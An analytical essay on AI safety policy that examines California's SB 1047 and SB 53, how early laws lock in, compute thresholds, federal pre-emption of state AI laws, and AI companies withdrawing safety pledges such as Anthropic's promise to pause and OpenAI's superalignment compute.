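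Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, proposed dividing it into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and seeking agreement on each. Scott Alexander, who quoted the proposal in Astral Codex Ten, doubted that it would work and asked where to find opponents who would accept a slightly weaker bill.

One of them turned out to be the governor. SB 53 kept SB 1047's transparency and whistleblower provisions, dropped the rest and became law, much as Ball had recommended. The supporters who predicted a harsher bill were wrong, at least about the next one. But audits, which Ball had used as an example, did badly in California, and SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, not just slightly weaker, so Alexander's doubt was also reasonable.

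The Carnegie diagnosis seems right about the start of the fight but less so about the end. If Wiener had shown a private draft to a few hostile lawyers, they could have objected to the perjury penalties, and he could have removed them before anyone campaigned against them. Those penalties were gone by August 2024, but Newsom still vetoed the bill. Better drafting might have left the bill with fewer enemies, but it probably would not have persuaded Newsom to accept the liability provisions.

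### Three other ways it could have gone

If nobody had introduced a bill in 2024, the sponsors' reputations would not have become part of the argument, and Andreessen Horowitz would have had less practice at campaigning against AI bills. But Newsom would have had no veto to soften, and so no obvious reason to appoint the advisory group when he did. Wiener would also have started 2025 without knowing which provisions the governor would refuse. He might easily have introduced something like SB 1047 then and received the same veto a year later. Incidents and public worry would probably have led California to pass some AI safety law eventually, but there is little reason to think that law would have been stronger than SB 53, unless the 2024 fight is in fact why Leading the Future exists.

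The most attractive alternative is a narrower bill in 2024. If Wiener had started with something like SB 53, California might have had its transparency rules a year sooner. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, which suggests that he could have accepted those rules earlier, but by then he could cite a report by experts he had chosen, including a leading opponent of SB 1047. He had no such report in 2024, and the companies might have fought a modest bill as hard as they fought SB 1047.

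A rough calculation can compare trying for the full bill with settling for a narrower one. Prediction markets gave SB 1047 a 33% chance of becoming law on the day before the veto. Suppose that SB 1047 was worth 100, that SB 53 is worth 50, and that a law like SB 53 had a 90% chance of following a defeat. Trying for the full bill was then worth about 33 + 30, or 63. A narrower bill equivalent to SB 53 and certain to pass would have been worth 50, ignoring the benefit of becoming law a year earlier. At those odds, the narrower bill is the better choice only if SB 53 is worth more than about 83% of SB 1047, which is hard to believe given the table of provisions. If the full bill had only a 10% chance, however, the threshold falls to about 53%, and the choice becomes close. The 90% figure also relies on hindsight, since few people could have been so confident in September 2024 that the same governor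 would sign a second bill.

The last possibility is that Newsom signed SB 1047. Developers would have faced audits from January 2026, and the attorney general could have gone to court before a dangerous release. The cost to industry might have been modest. Alexander noted that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average after the veto, the same as the NASDAQ. The veto removed a one-in-three chance of the law, so if investors had expected the law to cut these companies' value by 3%, the shares should have gained an extra 1%. Normal daily price movements could hide a gain that small, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded, so this is weak evidence against a modest cost but decent evidence against a very large one.

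Newsom's worry about smaller models would have seemed more justified within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public model on many tests, although DeepSeek reported using far less computing than SB 1047's threshold. Starting in 2027, the state could have lowered that threshold, but only the legislature could have removed the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million. SB 53 would not cover such a model either.

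If SB 1047 had been signed, its opponents would also have had more to fight. Patashnik's point about adopted policies applies here, since each audit and penalty would have given AI companies another reason to want the law repealed. Something like Leading the Future might have appeared a year sooner and with more money, and companies would have had a stronger reason to ask Congress to override California. Even so, they would have been trying to repeal a law with 62% support in the state, and advocates would have been defending audits and liability instead of trying to regain them.

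## How an early law can block a better one

California enacted SB 53, which is weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. Some people in AI safety worry that weak laws like this make stronger ones harder to pass. People may plan their work and budgets around the weak law, and legislators may feel they have dealt with the subject. The law may rely on a measurement that stops reflecting the danger, or a weak national law may override stronger state ones.

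### Why adopted rules tend to stay

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) explains lock-in with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Adding a ball can change the share of red by up to 17 percentage points when the urn holds three balls, but by no more than 0.1 points when it holds 1,000. The share of red therefore settles, and chance in the first few draws largely determines its final level.

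A law can become harder to replace each year it is in use. Suppose a state requires AI developers to publish safety plans. Companies hire people to write the plans, and an agency trains staff to check them. A later proposal to replace the plans with government testing would threaten those jobs and force companies and the agency to learn a new system. Pierson thinks such switches are harder in politics than in business because no competitor can drive a bad agency into bankruptcy, and because the politicians who make a change face its drawbacks while their successors get the benefits. Legislators also often make laws hard to reverse because they fear who will hold power next.

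An early law does not always block a better one. A law that nobody has yet had to obey should create little lock-in. Governments can force a switch when the cost is low, as Britain did with the metric system. A weak rule may also help a stronger one that builds on it. A company that already publishes safety plans can accept an audit of them more easily than a company that has never written a plan.

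Legislators may also lose interest once they have passed a law, or treat an existing law as a reasonable limit. California's SB 53 seems to have held back a stronger law in New York, where it probably gave Governor Hochul a convenient compromise when she insisted on weakening the RAISE Act. It did not stop Illinois from later going beyond both laws by requiring audits.

Waiting is risky too, because people also adapt to the technology itself. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change while its effects are poorly understood, but that changing it has become slow and expensive by the time people understand them, a problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. He cited an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to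 correct. On that view, advocates should worry more about how hard an early law will be to fix than about whether it is right.

### What a compute threshold catches

Many AI laws apply only to models whose training used more than a set number of computing operations, called a *compute threshold*. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covered the strongest models of 2023, while Biden's was meant for the next generation.

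Legislators had good reasons to count operations. More computation usually produced a more capable model, developers could estimate the number of operations before training began, and a high limit spared small companies and universities. There was also no agreed test of dangerousness to use instead.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^24 three years later, below both limits. Even with a halving time of 14 months, at the slow end of Epoch's range, it would need 1.7 × 10^25 and fall below the American limit.

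The thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses to answer questions. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have sold models that solve harder problems by working on them for longer. Two models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations both fall below the American threshold, even if one uses a hundred times as much computation on each answer.

Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and training budgets grow, so more developers cross any fixed limit, including some whose models are far from the best. A threshold can therefore cover a mediocre model that was trained inefficiently while missing a more efficient one that is dangerous. The largest companies probably still cross 10^26 with their main models, so the limit still has some use. It most clearly misses developers like DeepSeek, whose published figures put R1 below even the European threshold.

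The 10^26 threshold in Biden's order has nevertheless outlasted the order. SB 1047, SB 53, a failed Utah bill and the leading proposal in Congress all used it. This looks like a small case of lock-in, since each new bill that uses the threshold gives lawyers and companies another reason to keep it.

### Europe delays its own law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them after ChatGPT made such models famous. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due in August 2026, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices a year later.

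European standards bodies did not finish the technical standards for complying with these rules in time, so the EU passed an amending law, the Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

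The Omnibus is evidence against strong lock-in, because legislators reopened the Act within two years, weakening it in some ways and strengthening it in others. It also shows a drawback of legislating before anyone knows how companies should comply. But the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, had already started in August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them.

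### The order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training, security and safety tests. A company could report that a model seemed dangerous and still release it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without Congress, and companies had had little time to adapt to the reporting rules.

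Some of the order's effects survived. The Commerce Department had created an AI safety institute to carry out much of the order, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A 2026 draft bill would have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year.

The order's critics in AI safety think it made Republicans see the field as a Biden project. Others reply that Republicans opposed it only weakly, mostly because they disliked regulation and Biden. Later events partly support this reply. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Trump administration ordered a voluntary programme to test AI models' hacking abilities. In June 2026, the administration also used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public.

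However, officials changed course only after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. Republican opposition was therefore reversible, but reversing it may have taken a shock, and no one knows how much of the delay the order caused.

### A national law that cancels state laws

Under *federal pre-emption*, a national law overrides state laws. Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. If Congress required an audit every year and Illinois required one every six months, Illinois could keep its rule under a floor but not under a ceiling.

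The table shows the main attempts to override state AI laws and their position at the start of December 2026.

| Attempt | Effect on states | Offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement of most AI-specific laws for ten years | Almost nothing | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits, and less broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws | A promise to seek a national standard | Cannot repeal state laws |
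| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | No laws specifically regulating AI development for three years | Federal transparency rules and audits | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on developers in transparency, audits or incident reporting | Federal rules in those areas, and emergency powers | A sponsor is rewriting it |
| Proposed rewrite, November 2026 | Only weaker state laws give way | Similar federal rules, some of them stronger | Full text not yet published |

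The June draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI risk, called it the best federal proposal yet for the most advanced AI systems, but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

Bullock argues for a federal law because state governments can't do some things well. Illinois requires audits, but developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the law sets only general standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors and write rules against conflicts of interest. It could also set a minimum quality for safety plans, whereas under SB 53 xAI can comply with a very thin one.

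Bullock objected that the draft would have displaced far more than state versions of the same rules. Courts would probably have asked whether a state law in practice controlled how companies develop AI, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court reasoned this way when it overturned a California ban on selling certain pork, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. The draft would therefore almost certainly have cancelled a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock worried even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the dangers may be more obvious. Congress has found it much harder than states to pass AI laws, so a rule that was adequate in 2026 might remain the only one "indefinitely".

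Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power none of those state laws provides. But federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through this power, so the act could displace other federal powers.

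In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan then proposed turning the ceiling into a floor, but that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Governors of both parties also asked Congress to preserve state authority. They wanted states to govern how people use AI and Washington to oversee national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. State laws on catastrophic risk may therefore be among the easiest for governors to give up.

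### Whether state safety bills provoked pre-emption

The backers of pre-emption also failed early. They lost by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 but were trying again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In their later bills, they asked for less and offered more. They also had the support of the president and a rich industry, so a small safety group could not expect to recover as easily from such a loss.

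There is direct evidence that state safety bills provoked some of this activity. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A month later, the White House published a plan for Congress that said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

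But pre-emption began as a response to state AI laws of every kind. When the House passed the moratorium in May 2025, no state had a law like SB 53. An industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills that year, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States were also regulating deepfakes, privacy and discrimination by algorithms. Companies would probably have sought a single national rule even if safety advocates had stayed silent, though safety laws became a main target in 2026.

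State laws may also have improved the federal offer. Obernolte supported the moratorium in 2025, when it offered states almost nothing. A year later he backed a draft bill that included audits and incident reports, and some of its transparency rules copied SB 53 almost word for word. Mythos helps explain the change, since Trahan said its hacking abilities motivated her to support the bill. But companies would have had less reason to accept federal rules if they had no state rules to escape.

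Time may strengthen the states' position further. Andy Jung, of the technology think tank TechFreedom, warned in May 2026 that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). In this case, lock-in would protect early laws that companies want to remove.

### Laws that are easier to correct

Defenders of early laws say that legislators can amend them, and that the laws create agencies and records and set a minimum standard for later efforts. CAISI's survival supports the point about agencies. Bullock adds that a poorly enforced statute still gives officials legal powers they can use if the politics change.

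Amendments have often weakened early AI laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with one based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Legislators also changed Europe's high-risk rules before companies had to obey them. An early law may therefore be most likely to be repealed or weakened in its first years, and become hard to improve only later.

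Legislators can try to keep their options open with a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. In the June draft, both the federal safety duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But anyone who wanted to renew the audits might have had to accept a longer freeze in exchange. Useful laws can also lapse by accident, as a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks did for about six weeks in autumn 2025 during a budget fight. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, thinks even a temporary freeze is too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

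Another design lets an agency adjust a threshold without a new law. The European Commission can change the 10^25 limit as technology develops, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions only a power to raise thresholds. Raising a threshold would spare developers who cross it only because computing has become cheaper, but would not cover dangerous models that need less computation. Agencies may also leave such powers unused. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary has been sceptical about AI safety, and that courts distrust agencies that read their powers broadly.

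Laws can also set dates for review. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature can ignore the advice. A scheduled review also gives opponents a chance to weaken the law, so advocates who expect to lose power soon may prefer a law that is harder to change.

A threshold that falls automatically would remove some of this dependence on later politicians. If a threshold of 10^26 halved every year, it would reach 10^25 after a little over three years, and opponents would have to act to stop it. However, legislators would need to guess the right rate in advance, and the falling threshold would eventually cover university laboratories and small companies. Legislators could avoid most of that burden by exempting developers that spend little on AI, but the law would then again miss a small developer with an efficient and dangerous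 model.

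## What happens when safety commitments are withdrawn

AI companies have promised many safeguards that no law requires. Safety advocates wanted these promises partly because a company can make one in weeks, whereas a law may take years. But a company can usually withdraw a promise just as quickly, without anyone else's permission.

### What a pledge is meant to do

A public pledge informs outsiders' decisions. If a company promises to stop training any model it can't make safe, a worried researcher may feel able to work there, and a legislator may think a law is less urgent. The pledge also binds the company, since breaking it would be embarrassing even if legal. And it gives rivals a reason to match it, because restraint puts them at less of a disadvantage when a competitor has accepted it too.

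When a company withdraws a safety commitment, it can harm people who relied on it. A researcher may have made a career decision on a false assumption, and a legislator may have lost time. If the embarrassment passes quickly, managers learn that they can break the next promise with little consequence too. Rivals can cite the withdrawal when they weaken their own pledges.

A company that makes a pledge before knowing its cost is more likely to withdraw it. Suppose a safeguard is worth 30 to a company, and breaking a public promise would lose it 70 through damaged trust. Once it has promised, it will pay up to 100 for the safeguard. The cost is equally likely to turn out to be 20, 80 or 200. A company that waits to find out will pledge only if the cost is 20, and will never break its promise. A company that pledges at once, perhaps because the promise attracts staff, will install the safeguard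 at a cost of 20 or 80 and withdraw at 200. Pledging early doubles the chance that the safeguard is installed, from one in three to two in three, but creates a one in three chance of a broken promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic set out safety levels for AI models, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the requirements for a model's level. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

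The promise was early because Anthropic did not yet know what keeping it would require. The company defined the safeguards for the third level but left the fourth for later, and compared the process to building an aeroplane while flying it. It promised to define tests for the fourth level before training any third-level model. In February 2026, nine months after it activated its third-level safeguards, it described the higher levels as still largely undefined. An EA Forum post from May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, had already accused it of retreating without saying so.

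Anthropic had encouraged people to take seriously its promise to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which the company submitted at the British government's prompting, called the promise perhaps the most notable feature of its scaling policy. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

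Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the version it replaced, using the policy itself and Williams and Freund's analysis in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

| Situation | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot make a dangerous model safe enough | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause; regular Risk Reports explain any decision to proceed |
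| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must admit the overall danger and press for regulation | Anthropic plans from the start for rivals that do not hold back |
| Anthropic clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | Same promise to pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Same promise to pause | Match them, and delay if necessary |
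| States try to steal a very powerful model | Stronger security required at higher levels | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |

For now, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which is a demanding standard. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a roadmap of public goals that it does not treat as binding.

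### Which reasons were new

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also argued that some future safeguards might be impossible without government help, and cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Its test results were also unclear. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that it was high.

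Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, and that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short. The commitment was meant to make the company act on danger, but it also gave the company a reason not to recognize it. Karnofsky did not think, however, that anyone had made an unreasonable decision.

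Anthropic probably had to use the policy to learn about this pressure and how unclear the tests would be. But in 2023 people already understood the problem of less careful rivals. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop these policies, had suggested that companies include an escape clause for this case. Anthropic could have promised to pause only if its rivals did. That promise would have impressed fewer people, but Anthropic would have had less to withdraw.

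Critics were angrier about how Anthropic had described its old commitment than about the new policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the site's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that people had relied on the promise and thought breaking it made later coordination between companies and governments harder. He gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

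Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but replied that the policy had always allowed for revision and that he had seen few specific examples of people who made important plans because of the promise. A commenter objected that he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to gain financially from the company's success. That is a reason to check his account against other people's, and Habryka's conversations support the critics' account of what employees said. Williams and Freund, who have less at stake, disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep.

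The promise produced safeguards before Anthropic withdrew it. Karnofsky believes the company would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate on this, including those dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. These protections resemble the safeguard that costs 80 in the example above, while security against the best state hackers resembles the one that costs 200.

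### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try within four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI, but the team never got it, according to people familiar with its work (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Quartz's summary of Kahn's report says OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time (quoted in Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team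 dedicated to preventing rogue AI*).

The pledge's wording makes the shortfall hard to measure. Twenty percent of the computing power secured by July 2023 was a fixed amount, so it became a smaller share as OpenAI bought more chips. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would get each year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%. Even if OpenAI's total had tripled by the time the team closed, the promised amount would still have been about 7% of it. OpenAI closed the team with more than three of the four years left, which weakens any argument that the rest would have come later.

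Outsiders learned about this from anonymous sources and departing staff, whereas Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons. When a company withdraws a commitment without announcing it, it can keep the benefits of a promise it is not honouring, and other people have less time to adjust their plans.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI had also promised that a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity, not investors, would control the company. In June 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important that the board could fire him.

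OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman had his job back within five days.

The directors did not describe this as a fight over safety, though other people often do. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 a law firm that had reviewed the dismissal blamed a breakdown in trust. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors had therefore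 used a safety control because they thought they could not rely on what Altman told them. If they had published these examples in November, some employees might have hesitated, although many also expected to sell valuable shares if the company stayed intact.

Toner and two other directors who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. This is an unusually clear option cost, because the directors most willing to use the board's power could not use it again. Their successors also knew that the staff could defeat the board. The nonprofit kept formal control when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, including the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments on safety oversight.

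The failure also hurt the reputation of effective altruism, to which Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, had ties. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the movement for the directors' decision. The movement's loss of standing is hard to separate from the damage FTX had done a year earlier. Jaan Tallinn, one of AI safety's main donors, said the crisis showed how fragile such voluntary schemes were. But neither Toner nor Ilya Sutskever, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, had become an outcast by September 2024, when Toner testified to a Senate subcommittee and Sutskever raised $1 billion for a new AI company.

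Many safety researchers later left OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of those working on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August 2024. The board's defeat and the broken promise of computing power may both have contributed.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

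METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, ten of which had signed in Seoul. The French company Mistral had signed but was not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in February, promised a finished version within three months and took until August. By this measure, most of the companies kept their promises, though some were late.

Publishing a framework is the easy part of the commitment, however. Each company chose its own limits, so it could keep its promise by setting them high or moving them later. Anthropic and other companies promised in Seoul not to build a model whose risks they could not contain. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise, but the company would still pass an audit that only checked whether it had published the required documents.

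### Whether later pledges became less credible

Some people stopped believing Anthropic. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did push the frontier, employees pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust it. Thezvi treats the company's new commitments as statements of intent, which he thinks have some value. He trusts a stand a company takes today more than one it promises to take later, and credits Anthropic with taking such a stand in its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reported on that dispute and the policy change together because they happened in the same week.

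These critics follow AI companies closely, and several had doubts before 2026. Nobody appears to have measured whether legislators or the public believed AI companies less after February. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Competition can lead several companies to weaken their promises without any of them copying another.

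Promises that a company makes just to see what happens are especially bad for its credibility. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, described the new policy as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most influence. Habryka answered that a company can't learn this by making firm commitments, because a commitment it is only trying out is not firm. A company can avoid the problem by saying that a commitment is a trial and giving it an end date.

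In a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Anthropic's withdrawal seven months earlier had evidently not stopped its main rival from matching its new pledge. This is weak evidence of trust, because matching a pledge is easy if nobody expects either company to keep it when doing so becomes difficult.

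On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", but courts still cannot enforce the accord.

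Both promises involve outside checks, which could make a later retreat easier to see. That depends largely on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish their findings. Under version 3.0, Anthropic selects its own reviewers and must use them only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. If evaluators under the new pledge need the company's permission to report a problem, outsiders will again have to rely on the company's word. At the start of December, the pledges were less than three months old, too recent to show what the companies will do when an evaluator objects to a profitable release.

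### What an abandoned pledge can leave behind

A pledge also lets critics hold a company to a standard it has accepted, when they could otherwise only express disapproval. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. No law had required Google to publish them.

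Pledges can also become law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count them among 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Williams and Freund, like Anthropic, see these frameworks as a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for advanced models. California and New York had already enacted their laws when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the withdrawal did not stop Illinois from passing a law five months later that went further by requiring audits.

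Legislators copied companies' safety frameworks but left out the promise to pause. Karnofsky has found it much easier to get a law that requires what companies already do, and he sees no law close to requiring a pause. SB 53 lets California fine large developers that break their published frameworks, which also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so it can revise its more ambitious goals without necessarily changing what the state can enforce. By the end of May 2026, it had revised version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy three times, according to its own version list.

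Even where the strategy worked, it took effort that could have gone into a direct campaign. In 2023, Habryka and others wanted the field to ask governments directly to slow AI development. Much of the field instead worked on tests for dangerous abilities and on company promises tied to the results. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into such plans, though another thought this was too high. Karnofsky replied that political support for slowing AI had been weaker than he had hoped, which counted even more heavily against asking for a pause. California's governor vetoed a much milder bill in 2024, so a direct campaign probably would not have won a law in those years. Habryka had not expected much early support either, and he valued a short pause mainly because it could make later ones more likely.

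## How losing campaigns build capacity

Many organisers think that a defeat can also make later attempts more likely to succeed, an idea they loosely call *losing forward*. The columnist Jim Hightower argues in Common Dreams (2019) that a good campaign that loses the vote still attracts new activists, teaches skills to everyone involved, wins support for particular issues, and builds networks that the next candidate can use.

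According to Commonweal, Rosa Luxemburg wrote in 1919, the day before paramilitaries murdered her, that the final victory would be built on every earlier failure. This claim is too broad to disprove, because any defeat might still come before a victory. A more useful version lists what a campaign can keep after a defeat and how that could help later.

| What a campaign can keep | How it helps the next attempt | How the campaign can lose it |
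|---|---|---|
| Trained staff and volunteers | They can start work at once and train others | They burn out or take other jobs |
| Donors | They pay for the months between campaigns | They decide the cause is hopeless |
| Lists of supporters | Organisers can ask the same people to call legislators | People move or lose interest |
| Drafted text | A legislator can fix the clauses that failed and reintroduce the rest | The sponsor leaves office |
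| Allied groups | Each can reach politicians whom the others can't | They blame each other for the defeat |
| Knowledge of opponents | Advocates can prepare replies and find the votes they lacked | Opponents change their arguments |

### Lawsuits that lost

Much of the research on useful defeats is about lawsuits. In *Winning Through Losing* (2011), the law professor Douglas NeJaime examined what gay rights groups did after *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the 1986 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law. Advocates used public outrage to recruit members and raise money, and took their case to state courts and legislatures. Between 1986 and 2003, when the Supreme Court reversed itself, at least 21 state advocacy groups formed and eleven states dropped their sodomy laws, eight of them because of court rulings.

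The defeat may have contributed little to this, since the AIDS epidemic was also driving people to organise in those years. In the 25 years before *Bowers*, 26 states dropped their sodomy laws, about one a year, compared with two every three years afterwards. The remaining states were probably harder to persuade, so the slower pace doesn't prove that the defeat did harm, but it doesn't show that losing sped up repeal either. The ruling also hurt gay people in other cases. A year later a federal appeals court reasoned that if states could make gay sex a crime, judges could hardly object when the government discriminated against gay people.

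Ben Depoorter gives a more dramatic example in *The Upside of Losing* (2013). In *Kelo v. City of New London*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that a Connecticut city could take people's homes for a private redevelopment. The decision angered people on both the left and the right, and within five years 43 states had changed their laws to restrict such seizures. The Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that brought the case, had hoped to win but knew that a loss would help it politically. However, the legal scholar Ilya Somin found that many of the new laws gave owners little protection.

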